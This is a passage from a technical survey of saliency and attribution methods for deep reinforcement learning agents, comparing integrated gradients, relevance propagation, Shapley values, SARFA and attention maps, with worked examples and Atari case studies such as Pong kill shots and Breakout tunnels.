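The second column is an example from Shrikumar and colleagues. At (1, 1), each input alone keeps the output at 1, so removing either one does not change the output, and perturbation fails as the gradient does. A blur map has the same weakness when two objects on the screen carry the same information. The half squared difference also exaggerates contrasts. In the first column, it would turn the falls of 0.4 and 0.1 into scores of 0.08 and 0.005, so the first input would look 16 times as important as the second instead of four times.

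One can also apply the method to a hidden layer, which then takes the place of the pixels. Suppose the layer's activations are a = A(x), and the rest of the network turns them into the critic's estimate, so that V(x) = F(a). With all activations at zero as the baseline, activation i receives

$$\phi_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha a)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

By the chain rule, the sum of a_i ∂F(αa)/∂a_i over all activations is the rate at which F(αa) changes as α grows. Adding up the parts therefore gives

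$$\sum_i \phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha = F(a) - F(0) = V(x) - F(0)$$

If V(x) is 0.9 and F(0) is 0.5, the contributions of the layer's activations sum to exactly +0.4. Activations that raise the estimate have positive contributions, and those that lower it have negative ones. F(0) is the output when every activation in the layer is zero, which usually differs from the value of a black image. In a convolutional layer, summing the contributions at each position gives a map that can be overlaid on the frame. The map is coarser than the frame, but it can be split by channel to show the effects of different objects, such as enemies and coins, separately.

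In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, and they recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off. The hidden-layer version takes less computation per point because only the later layers have to run again.

The result depends on the baseline, because the formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i. A pixel with the same colour as the baseline therefore always scores zero. With a black baseline, a black pit in the floor would not show up on the map, even if the agent was avoiding it. In the test by Xing and colleagues, integrated gradients with 50 points had an AUC of 0.900, better than the plain gradient but worse than blurring.

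Sundararajan and colleagues support the method with axioms, conditions that any such method should meet. One is that the parts add up to the change in output, and another is that two networks with the same output for every input get the same map. Among methods that integrate gradients along a path, theirs is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such proofs fix the type of method and the path in advance. The proofs do not guarantee that the baseline suits a particular game.

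### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed dividing up the output itself. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to f(x). Each unit then passes its relevance back to the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

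R_j is the relevance of unit j in one layer, and q_ij measures how much unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j, for example unit i's activation times the connecting weight. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back relevances of 4 and 2. The fractions each unit passes back add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer down to the pixels.

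Contributions can be negative, and the shares become unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The alpha-beta rule therefore divides the two kinds separately, giving the positive contributions a total weight of α and the negative ones −β. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) notes that total relevance stays the same if α − β = 1. For game-playing agents, Beylier and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0, which follows only the positive contributions. They chose the method because it produces sharp maps with little computation, although their procedure needs more than one backward pass. They find the units in the last hidden layer that hold 90% of the relevance, then trace each unit back to the pixels separately.

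Splitting each unit's relevance equally among its inputs would also preserve the total, so preserving the total does not make a division correct. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), which applies the method to Atari networks, lists several rules that all preserve relevance but produce maps that differ in how sparse they are and how much negative evidence they show.

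The map also depends on how the network computes its output. The saturating function can be built from ReLUs in at least two ways that agree for all non-negative inputs:

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

At (0.9, 0.6) the ReLU in the first version is off, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant and no relevance reaches the inputs. In the second version, the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 sends all the relevance through the first ReLU, which splits it into 0.6 and 0.4 between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this dependence on implementation a basic flaw, because two training runs could produce networks that behave identically but have different maps. If the rule instead lets positive and negative contributions cancel and gives the constants a share, it reduces to the gradient times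 the input, which is zero for both versions.

Shrikumar and colleagues designed a related method, DeepLIFT, which takes the difference between the network's output and its output for a reference input, and divides that difference among the input features. This lets it handle saturation in a single backward pass. Like relevance propagation, it can give different maps for networks that behave identically.

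### Removing objects and sharing credit

Blurring works on patches that may cut through an object or cover two at once. Object saliency, which *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) describes among the methods in use for reinforcement learning, first finds the objects by comparing the frame with stored pictures of them. It then masks one object at a time, typically by painting over it in the background colour, and records the change in the action value:

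$$w_o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_{-o},a)$$

Here s₋ₒ is the frame without object o. The sign shows whether the object raised or lowered the value. A frame with ten objects needs only eleven passes. For a policy network, a logit or a probability can replace Q. The method needs a picture of every kind of object, and anything without one, such as a gap between platforms, can't appear on the map.

Masking one object at a time has the same weakness as in the second column of the table: if either of two objects would be enough for the agent, both look irrelevant. Shapley values avoid this by removing objects in every possible combination. They start from an input with everything removed and put the parts back one by one. Each part gets the change in output when it returns, averaged over all possible orders:

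$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here n is the number of parts and f(S) is the output when only the parts in the set S are present. Missing parts take a reference value, such as the background colour for an object or an average value for a coordinate. For the saturating function at (0.9, 0.6), the first input adds 0.9 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.65. The second input gets 0.35. At (1, 1), each input gets 0.5.

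Shapley values also add up to the difference between the output and its reference value, but they can divide that difference among the inputs quite differently than integrated gradients do. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values assign half to each input, because the output stays at zero until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these results to the other is somewhat subjective.

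Computing exact Shapley values requires the output for every subset of the parts. This takes 4 runs for two coordinates and 1,024 for ten objects, but about 10⁷⁷ for the 256 patches of an Atari frame. For images, it is therefore necessary to sample some of the orders in which parts can be added, which takes one run per part for each order.

### Attention built into the agent

Some agents produce a saliency map as they play. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) added an attention module to a standard network and trained it with PPO. For each position in the last convolutional layer, the module calculates a positive weight from the features there and multiplies the features by it. To draw the map, they colour the area of the frame that feeds into each position, with a brightness proportional to the position's weight. The map needs no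 extra passes through the network, and the agents scored about as well as those without the module. But the module must be present from the start of training, so the method can't explain an agent already trained without it.

An attention weight measures how much the network amplifies a position, not how much that position influences the output. Suppose one position has a weight of 0.8 and a feature of strength 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a feature of strength 3. They pass on 0.08 and 0.6, so the second position sends the stronger signal even though it is darker on the map. Later layers may discard either signal or use it to make an action less likely, and the weights don't show whether this happens. Sundararajan and colleagues also point out that in a network with memory, an input may affect the output through the memory, bypassing attention.

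The positions on the map are also imprecise, because each position in the last convolutional layer of the standard network combines information from a 36 by 36 pixel square of the 84 by 84 frame. Nikulin and colleagues also built a version whose positions cover smaller areas. Its maps were much sharper, but the agents scored lower.

### Inputs the agent never met in training

Blurring, masking and Shapley values all require running the network on frames that the game never produces. The output may then change because the network has lost information it normally uses, or because the frame is unfamiliar. In Breakout, for example, the network might not detect a heavily blurred ball. The screen normally has no ball only after the agent has lost one, so the critic's estimate could drop, and the map would show the ball as important even if its exact position hardly mattered. A half-blurred ball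 might resemble nothing from training, which would make the network's response hard to predict.

Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to test saliency methods by altering the pixels ranked as important. They could not tell whether a surprising result came from the altered images, the network or the method, which was one reason they turned to axioms. Yet integrated gradients also evaluate the network at unnatural inputs, because the path from a black image passes through dimmed frames that no game displays. On a hidden layer, the path scales all activations down together, and perhaps no image produces such a pattern. The problem is worse for Shapley values, because most of their combinations leave out many parts at once.

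The plain gradient requires only the real frame, but it describes the effect of changing single pixels independently, and real frames seldom change that way. Relevance propagation and attention weights also need no altered frames, but they do not measure the effect of a change. Checking whether a bright region affects the output therefore still requires an altered input of some kind.

The problem is worse for an agent than for an image classifier because the agent's training images are less varied. A classifier usually learns from a broad collection of photographs, while an agent sees one game and, late in training, mostly the situations that its own policy leads to. Even a small edit can produce an image outside this range. Using several replacements, such as a blur, the background colour and a patch from another frame, helps somewhat, because a region that matters under all of them is less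 likely to have scored highly only because one replacement produced a strange image. If the simulator allows it, moving or deleting the object in the game and redrawing the frame is better. This produces an image that the game can draw, although the agent may never have been in that situation.

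## What saliency explains in a Q-network, a critic and a policy

A saliency map is as easy to compute for a policy as for a Q-network, but it explains something different. A change in a Q-value is a change in predicted return, while a change in a logit affects the policy only if it changes the differences between the logits.

### The same blur in Q-values and in logits

Suppose a network has two outputs, one per action, and blurring a patch of the frame adds 5 to both, changing them from (1, 0) to (6, 5). Half the squared difference is ½ × (25 + 25) = 25. If the outputs are Q-values, the network now predicts 5 more units of return for either action, so the patch has a large effect on the predicted return, though the agent would still choose the same action. If the outputs are logits, the action probabilities stay at 0.73 and 0.27, so the patch would be bright on the map even though blurring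 it has no effect on behaviour.

Another problem is that the score can be large when the policy is nearly certain, even if the action probabilities barely change. If a blur lowers one logit from 10 to 8 while the other stays at 0, the score is ½ × 4 = 2, but the probability of the preferred action falls by only about 0.0003. A blur that lowers the first logit from 0.5 to −0.5 instead scores only 0.5, even though it reverses the agent's preference.

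| Logits before | Logits after | Half squared difference | Change in probability of the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (6, 5) | 25 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | (8, 0) | 2 | −0.0003 |
| (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 | −0.245 |

The score ranks these blurs in the opposite order to their effect on the agent's behaviour.

Subtracting the mean logit before comparing removes the effect of the common shift, and the three scores become 0, 1 and 0.25. The near-certain policy still gets a higher score than the one whose preferred action changes. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the score is meant to measure. Cutting the preferred action's lead by a fifth, from 10 to 8, hardly changes what the agent does now, but several such changes together could make it switch actions.

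This also suggests why Greydanus and colleagues got sharper maps from logits than from action probabilities. When an agent is confident, blurring any part of the image hardly changes its action probabilities, so a map based on them is nearly blank. A map based on logits avoids this problem, but it also picks up shifts common to all the logits, which don't affect the probabilities.

### Choosing the output

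The right output depends on what one wants to explain. The table lists the usual candidates.

| Output | What a bright patch affects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State value V | The estimated return from this state | Says nothing about the choice between actions |
| Q of the chosen action | The estimated return from that action | The other actions' values may have changed just as much |
| Advantage of the chosen action | How much better the action is than the policy's average | Usually stays at zero for an agent that always takes the best action |
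| Logit of the chosen action | The raw score of that action | May reflect a shift common to all actions |
| Log-probability of the chosen action | How likely the action is | Hardly changes when the action is nearly certain |
| Divergence between action distributions | The policy's probabilities as a whole | Does not show which action gained |

The advantage reveals little about an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q, because V then equals that highest Q and the chosen action's advantage is zero. It stays at zero after a blur unless the blur gives another action the highest Q. The gap between the best and second-best Q-values is more useful, because it shows how close the agent is to switching actions.

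For a policy network, the corresponding quantity is the difference between two logits. Adding the same constant to both logits leaves the difference unchanged, and the difference does not saturate when the policy is confident. Using it requires choosing an alternative action to compare with, which can make the explanation more precise. For example, a driving agent may steer left rather than right for one reason and steer left rather than brake for another.

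The log-probability of an unlikely action can also be informative. In the example with logits of 10 and 0, lowering the first logit to 8 makes the other action about seven times as likely, although its probability is still only 0.03%. That increase would matter if the action caused a crash.

If the agent was trained with an entropy bonus, one can also convert changes in log-probability into units of reward. But the conversion holds only for situations the agent has learned to handle, which may not include blurred frames.

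### SARFA: explaining one chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a saliency score specific to the action an agent chose. They motivate it with a chess position in which White's best move traps Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move, so a map of Q or V highlights that queen, although it has no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different move more attractive, so a map of the whole policy highlights the pawn.

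Their method, SARFA, has one term for each of these problems. The specificity term first turns the Q-values into shares with a softmax, then measures how much the share of the chosen action â falls when a feature is removed:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

Here s′ is the state without the feature. If every Q-value falls by the same amount, Δp is zero.

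The relevance term leaves out the chosen action and calculates the shares of the remaining actions among themselves. It then measures how far the removal changes those shares, using the KL divergence D, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D}$$

K is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and approaches 0 as the change grows. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either of them is low:

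$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose three actions have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and the agent chooses the first. The table compares SARFA with the drop in the chosen action's Q-value and with half the sum of the squared changes in all three Q-values.

| Q-values after removing the feature | Fall in chosen Q | Half squared difference | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2, −3): all actions get worse | 3 | 13.5 | 0 |
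| (0, 1, 0): only the chosen action gets worse | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| (2, 1, 3): another action gets better | 0 | 4.5 | 0.48 |

Both simpler scores are highest for the feature that affects all actions equally. SARFA gives that feature a score of zero and ranks the feature that specifically supports the chosen action highest. The feature in the bottom row still gets a fairly high score, because the relevance term lowers it only from 0.59 to 0.48.

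It is also debatable whether SARFA should lower the score in that case. Suppose an agent takes the long way because a wall blocks the short way. Removing the wall would make the short route better without changing the value of the long one. The wall explains the agent's choice well, but SARFA treats this kind of effect as a sign that a feature is irrelevant.

For value-based agents, the softmax also makes Δp depend on the scale of the rewards. If two actions have Q-values of 1.0 and 0.9, removing a feature that accounts for the whole difference gives a Δp of only 0.025. Multiplying all rewards by 100 makes the values 100 and 90, and Δp becomes 0.5, although the agent's choices are the same. A policy network doesn't have this problem because, with its logits in place of Q-values, P is the probability that the agent takes the action. SARFA therefore suits policy-gradient agents at least as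 well as the value-based agents for which its formulas were written.

### How well SARFA did in tests

To test whether the maps help people, Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. The players saw each puzzle either without a map or with one of three kinds of map.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
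| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Change in the chosen move's Q-value | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

Players apparently did worse with a poor map than with no map. Puri and colleagues observed that maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. The figure of 24.6% is doubtful because the paper also describes the maps based on the chosen move's Q-value as marginally better than no map.

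In another test, three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles. SARFA matched the majority view better than the other two methods, with an AUC of 0.92. The AUC did not change when the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from each board. The harmonic mean also did better than either term alone and three other ways of combining them.

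These tests show that SARFA's maps highlight pieces that good players consider important. They are weaker evidence about learned agents, because the moves and values came from Stockfish, a chess engine that searches possible continuations and evaluates positions with heuristics. For neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, the paper gives individual examples from chess, Go and Atari games. SARFA highlighted smaller areas of the screen for the Atari agents, which were the actor-critic agents of Greydanus and colleagues.

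SARFA's maps change with the action. In one chess position, a queen move protects a pawn, and SARFA highlights the pawn when explaining that move but not when explaining either of two alternatives. However, like object masking, SARFA can miss pieces that matter only in combination, and it cannot show that an empty square matters.

### A Q-network with separate value and advantage maps

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the distinction between state value and advantage into the network itself. Their dueling network is a Q-network whose shared image-processing layers feed two branches. One branch outputs a single number for the state, and the other outputs one number per action. A final step combines them:

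$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big)$$

where n is the number of actions.

"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" presents gradient maps of a Q-network's separate value and advantage branches for Enduro, a racing game in which the player overtakes other cars. The value branch responded to the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage branch responded to a car immediately in front, but to little in the image when no cars were ahead, since steering left or right then made almost no difference. An ordinary Q-network's map for one action would combine both branches' patterns, so the horizon might look like a reason for steering left.

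The published maps illustrate the idea, but they cover only two moments of one game, so they don't show how often the separation is this clean. They show that a value-based agent benefits from the same separation that an actor-critic agent has from the start. The advantage branch alone is enough to choose an action, just as the actor is.

The network subtracts the mean advantage because otherwise one could add 100 to V and subtract 100 from every advantage without changing any Q-value, and neither branch would have a definite meaning. Subtracting the mean makes V equal to the average of the Q-values. If these are 6, 5 and 4, V is 5, although the best action is worth 6. A state-value map drawn from this branch would therefore show the average over all actions, including bad ones the agent never takes. Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting the largest advantage, which makes V equal to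 the highest Q-value, but they preferred the mean because it made training more stable.

Like logits, the raw outputs of the advantage branch can all shift by the same constant without affecting the result. For example, adding 5 to each leaves every Q-value unchanged, because the final step subtracts their mean. A saliency map of this branch should therefore use the outputs after the mean is subtracted.

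### Why the critic's map does not explain the actor's choice

With an actor-critic agent, it is tempting to treat the critic's map as an explanation of the agent's behaviour, particularly if actor and critic share most of one network. But each output combines the shared activity with its own weights. Let h be the activity of the last shared layer and Δh the change in that activity caused by a blur. If both outputs are weighted sums of h, then

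$$\Delta V = w_V \cdot \Delta h, \qquad \Delta(z_a - z_b) = (w_a - w_b)\cdot \Delta h$$

where z_a and z_b are the logits of two actions. Either change can be zero when the other is large.

Suppose the shared layer of a Breakout agent has two units. One counts the remaining bricks, and the other shows whether the ball is to the left or right of the paddle. The critic could use only the brick count, since it limits how many points are left to earn, while the actor uses only the ball's position. Covering some bricks would then change only the value estimate, and covering the ball would change only the action. The saliency maps for the critic and the actor would have no bright area in common, although both outputs come from the same layer.

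In Greydanus and colleagues' agents, whose actor and critic shared a layer, the regions that most affected the actor's output were generally very different from those that affected the critic's. Where the two saliency maps overlap, they show that both outputs respond to the same object, but they don't establish that the actor uses the critic's estimate.

The critic's saliency map could help explain why an agent learned a particular habit, because the critic influences the policy during training. Explaining why the trained agent moved left in a given frame requires a saliency map of the actor.

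### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Information can determine an agent's action without affecting how much reward it gets, so even a saliency map of the actor doesn't show whether the highlighted input matters to performance. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives the example of an agent that turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. If both routes are equally short, the sign determines the turn but contributes nothing to the agent's performance.

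They also show that explaining a value function does not fill this gap. In a grid of four squares, the agent should always move north. It loses 1 per move and gains 10 on reaching a goal, so its return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. Someone who does not know the agent's position would predict a return of 8.5. Learning that it is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, so the row coordinate has a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent moves north whether or not it knows its row, so knowing the row has no effect on the return it gets.

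Conversely, a saliency map of the value function can miss features that the agent needs in order to act well. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an optimal agent always draws, so its value function is zero in every position and no square has any influence on it. If the opponent has two in a row, the agent must see those two marks to block and keep the draw, but the map leaves them blank.

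*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* turns this into three separate calculations, each of which asks what happens when only some features of the state are known:

- For behaviour, it takes the average probability of an action over all states that share the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them.
- For outcome, it takes the expected return when the agent uses those averaged probabilities in the state being explained and its normal policy everywhere else.
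- For prediction, it takes the average value estimate over the states that share the known features.

Shapley values then divide the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing among the features.

The framework's running example is a car that passes two junctions. The first junction's sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the second's points left and reads 2 miles. The car follows the signs. Each turn gives a reward of −1, and arriving gives 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. At the first junction, a wrong turn leads to an equally short route. At the second, it takes the car off the map and ends the run with a return of −1.

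| Shapley value of each feature | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome: return the car gets | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Direction and distance have equal values throughout, so the table gives one number for both. At the second junction, the car would turn each way half the time without either feature and get an average return of 4. With both, the average rises to 9, and each feature gets half of the increase. At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect the return. It lowers the estimate because it shows that the car is still far away.

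The arrow and the distance get equal values, even though the car follows only the arrow, because the framework replaces a missing feature with values from states the car actually visits. In those states, 10 miles always goes with a right turn, so the distance alone predicts the turn. Filling in the missing feature independently of the others gives an unused feature a value of zero, but it requires evaluating the policy on signs that do not exist, such as one that points right at 2 miles. The first method shows which information is associated with the behaviour, while the second comes closer to showing which information the network uses.

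The three explanations can also differ in a game with more features. In a small version of Mastermind, the agent has to find a two-letter code of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is right, which leaves AB and BA. This clue contributes strongly to the next guess and to the agent's return. But it lowers the predicted return, because a clue of zero would have left BB as the only possibility.

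Information sometimes harms performance. In a taxi game, Beechey and colleagues found that before the agent had picked up the passenger, knowing the destination reduced its expected return. When the agent knew the destination but not the passenger's location, it became more likely to drive to the destination first. A saliency score that is never negative would show that the destination mattered, but not that knowing it reduced the expected return.

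None of these explanations depends on the training algorithm. Explaining the outcome requires the policy and a way to measure returns, so it works for a REINFORCE agent without a critic. The main obstacle is again the amount of computation that exact Shapley values require.

In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) reduce this computation by training networks to predict the results. One network estimates what the agent would do or receive with some features hidden, and another learns the Shapley values from these estimates. In a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values are available, each network's mean squared error fell below 0.01. Errors in the first network's estimates carried over to the Shapley values.

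The method also ran on a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training the two networks to explain behaviour took about 1.9 million updates in total, no more than for a version with 30 features and far fewer states. Nobody can calculate the exact values at this size, so the result shows only that training converges and doesn't establish that the explanations are correct. In one example, the guesses that identified the code had high values and the unused rows of the board had none, as expected. Camera images are harder still, because they have thousands of pixels and the agent's recorded experience covers only a tiny fraction of the possible images.

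### Four algorithms on the same Atari games

Differences between the saliency maps of a DQN agent and a PPO agent could come from the output chosen for the map or from what the agents learned. Beylier and colleagues made the comparison more even by tracing relevance from the same hidden layer in every agent. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The algorithms were A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average. All the networks had the same design up to their last hidden layer.

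They added up the saliency of all the pixels belonging to each object, such as the ball, the paddle or the bricks, and averaged the totals over 50 fixed frames, instead of judging individual maps by eye. The resulting profile shows how saliency is divided among the objects. Large objects tend to get higher totals because they cover more pixels, but this affects all agents equally when the frames are the same. Because the frames are fixed, any change in the profile during training comes from the network.

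In Breakout, the share of the profile taken up by the bricks and the score display at first fell for all four algorithms, and the share of the ball and paddle rose, before the agents' results had noticeably improved. Later, the bricks reached about 60% of the profile for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20% for A2C and PPO. Playing strength alone doesn't explain this difference, because QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO, at around 400 points, while DQN scored about 200.

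The profiles differed by algorithm in all four games. The statistic used to compare them is 0 if agents trained by different algorithms are as alike as those trained by the same one, and 1 if the groups are completely separate. It ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. A2C and PPO agents therefore had consistent profiles of their own, so policy-gradient training did not make the maps too erratic to compare.

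To find out whether the profiles said anything about behaviour, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr approached −1 during training, which means the agents lost nearly all their reward. For A2C and PPO, it stayed close to 0. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above it had no measurable effect on any agent. The profiles had correctly indicated which agents would fail when the bricks looked different.

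One possible explanation is that a Q-network has to predict the return, which depends on how many bricks are left, while a policy only has to hit the ball. This explanation is uncertain because the critics in A2C and PPO also predict the return, and they share with the actors the hidden layer from which the profiles come. The shared layer also means that the profiles do not cleanly separate the information behind an actor's choice from that behind a critic's estimate. The recolouring test is more direct evidence about the actor because it measures how well the agent plays.

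Another explanation is the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse during training. A2C and PPO learn only from recent experience. The researchers trained further agents with buffers of between 100 and 1,000,000 steps. The bricks' share of the profile was about 60% with large buffers and about 25% with small ones, which is close to the level for A2C and PPO. DQN also coped better with recoloured bricks when its buffer was small. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. At least part of the difference between the two families therefore comes from the data they train on, not from whether the network outputs action values or a policy. However, each setting had only three agents, and the algorithms differed in other ways, such as their learning rates.

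The main results used layer-wise relevance propagation. The researchers repeated the measurements in Breakout and Space Invaders with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring, using five agents per algorithm. The exact shares of saliency changed, but they developed in broadly the same way during training, and DQN and QR-DQN favoured the bricks under every method. SmoothGrad was a partial exception because it also gave the bricks a larger share for A2C and PPO. Beylier and colleagues suggest that its noise spreads saliency from the ball and the score display into the brick area. A researcher using only SmoothGrad might have concluded that all four algorithms rely heavily on the bricks, but the recolouring test would have shown that A2C and PPO do not.

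The reward can change a profile as much as the algorithm can. In a custom version of Pong with two balls, all the agents used A2C, but their rewards differed. When only the first ball earned rewards, it had the larger share of the profile. When hitting the second ball also earned a reward, that ball had the larger share, and in a separate test the agents usually went for it. The two groups of profiles were almost completely separate, with a statistic of 0.97.

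## What saliency maps of game-playing agents showed, and how those readings were tested

Researchers often use a saliency map to judge an agent's strategy, for example whether it is aiming at a target or repeating memorised moves. The map alone does not settle such questions, so researchers need to test their reading of it separately. Most of these readings and tests come from Atari games.

### The kill shot in Pong

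Greydanus and colleagues trained their actor-critic agents for 40 million frames per game with A3C, a method that runs many copies of a game in parallel. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent in more than 95% of games, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching the agent play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

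As the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. After the kill shot, the saliency centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting a deterministic game. The ball and the opponent respond to the same moves in the same way every time, so a precise series of actions wins the point and the agent hardly needs to watch either of them. On this reading, the agent has overfitted to one opponent.

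Another possible explanation is the agent's memory. The blur changes only the current frame, so the ball could look unimportant even if the agent had tracked it all along.

Greydanus and colleagues ran a preliminary test of memory. They shrank the numbers in the agent's memory by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, while Space Invaders showed no clear pattern. The agent may rely on its memory most at that moment, or, as they point out, the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance then, because a small error can make the paddle miss the ball. An equally small disturbance to the current image would have been a useful comparison.

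Changing the opponent tests for overfitting more directly, and the evidence here comes from value-based agents. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) describes a standard DQN agent that also perfected a kill shot after a few million steps, always aimed at the upper or lower part of the screen. It adds that a small change in the opponent's behaviour can totally confuse such an agent, which supports the idea that Pong agents overfit to their opponent. Both policy-gradient and value-based agents found the same trick, which suggests that the game causes the overfitting.

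*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tested a different reading. In its maps of DQN agents playing Pong, the ball and both paddles were bright, which suggests that the agent looks at the opponent to aim the ball past it. The researchers then hid the opponent. An agent that used the opponent only for aiming should still have hit the ball, but this one, which had easily beaten the visible opponent, could no longer return it. The map had correctly marked the opponent as important, but the agent had probably been using the opponent's height on the screen, which is correlated with the ball's, to work out where the ball was rather than to aim.

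### A test with a known answer

Greydanus and colleagues also built a case in which, unlike in these examples, they knew beforehand what the agent was using. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, one for each action. For some agents, the pixel that lit up marked the action a strong expert agent would most likely choose, so these agents could do well by reading the hint and ignoring the game. Control agents saw random values in the same place. Agents in both groups learned to predict the expert's actions, and after 3 million frames they all scored at or above human level. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

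In all three games, the saliency maps of agents that had real hints differed clearly from those of the control agents. The hint pixels were bright in the first group's maps, while the control agents' maps highlighted objects in the game.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case, using a feature they had inserted themselves. It was also an easy case, because the hint pixels revealed the whole answer and were always in the same place, away from the other objects. The test shows that blurring can find a decisive input to a policy network, but these agents learned by imitating an expert, not from rewards through policy-gradient training.

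Greydanus and colleagues asked 31 students to compare an overfitted Breakout agent with a control agent. The students first watched videos of both agents playing, then watched the same videos with saliency maps. Each time, they said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Shown | Can't tell | Overfitted agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

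The maps helped, though the group was small and the increase for the control agent was seven students. Everyone saw the maps second, so watching the videos again may also have had some effect. With the maps, 67.7% correctly said the overfitted agent mainly used the hint pixels. A quarter still thought this agent had the more robust strategy.

### Tunnels in Breakout

The best-known reading of an Atari saliency map concerns Breakout. Strong agents often clear a column of bricks at one side of the wall, opening a tunnel. The ball can then pass through and bounce around above the wall, hitting many bricks in a row. A natural interpretation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

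Greydanus and colleagues expected the possible tunnel locations to be bright from early in the game, but the critic's map was fairly dark at first. Twenty frames later, the far left of the wall was bright, and it stayed bright for the next 70 frames. They described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame and leaving that mode once the tunnel is finished.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested the idea that agents aim at tunnels. They used Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object and then redraws the screen. If an agent has learned to recognise tunnels in general, moving the bricks sideways should move the bright area on the saliency map with them.

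Atrey and colleagues trained an agent with A2C, which is closely related to A3C, and found a frame in which the tunnel was bright in the saliency map. The tunnel became less bright when they shifted the bricks to the left and brighter when they shifted them to the right. The ball and paddle were on the right in that frame, so their distance from the tunnel might have made the difference. To check this, they also mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, but the pattern around the tunnel still did not carry over to the other side.

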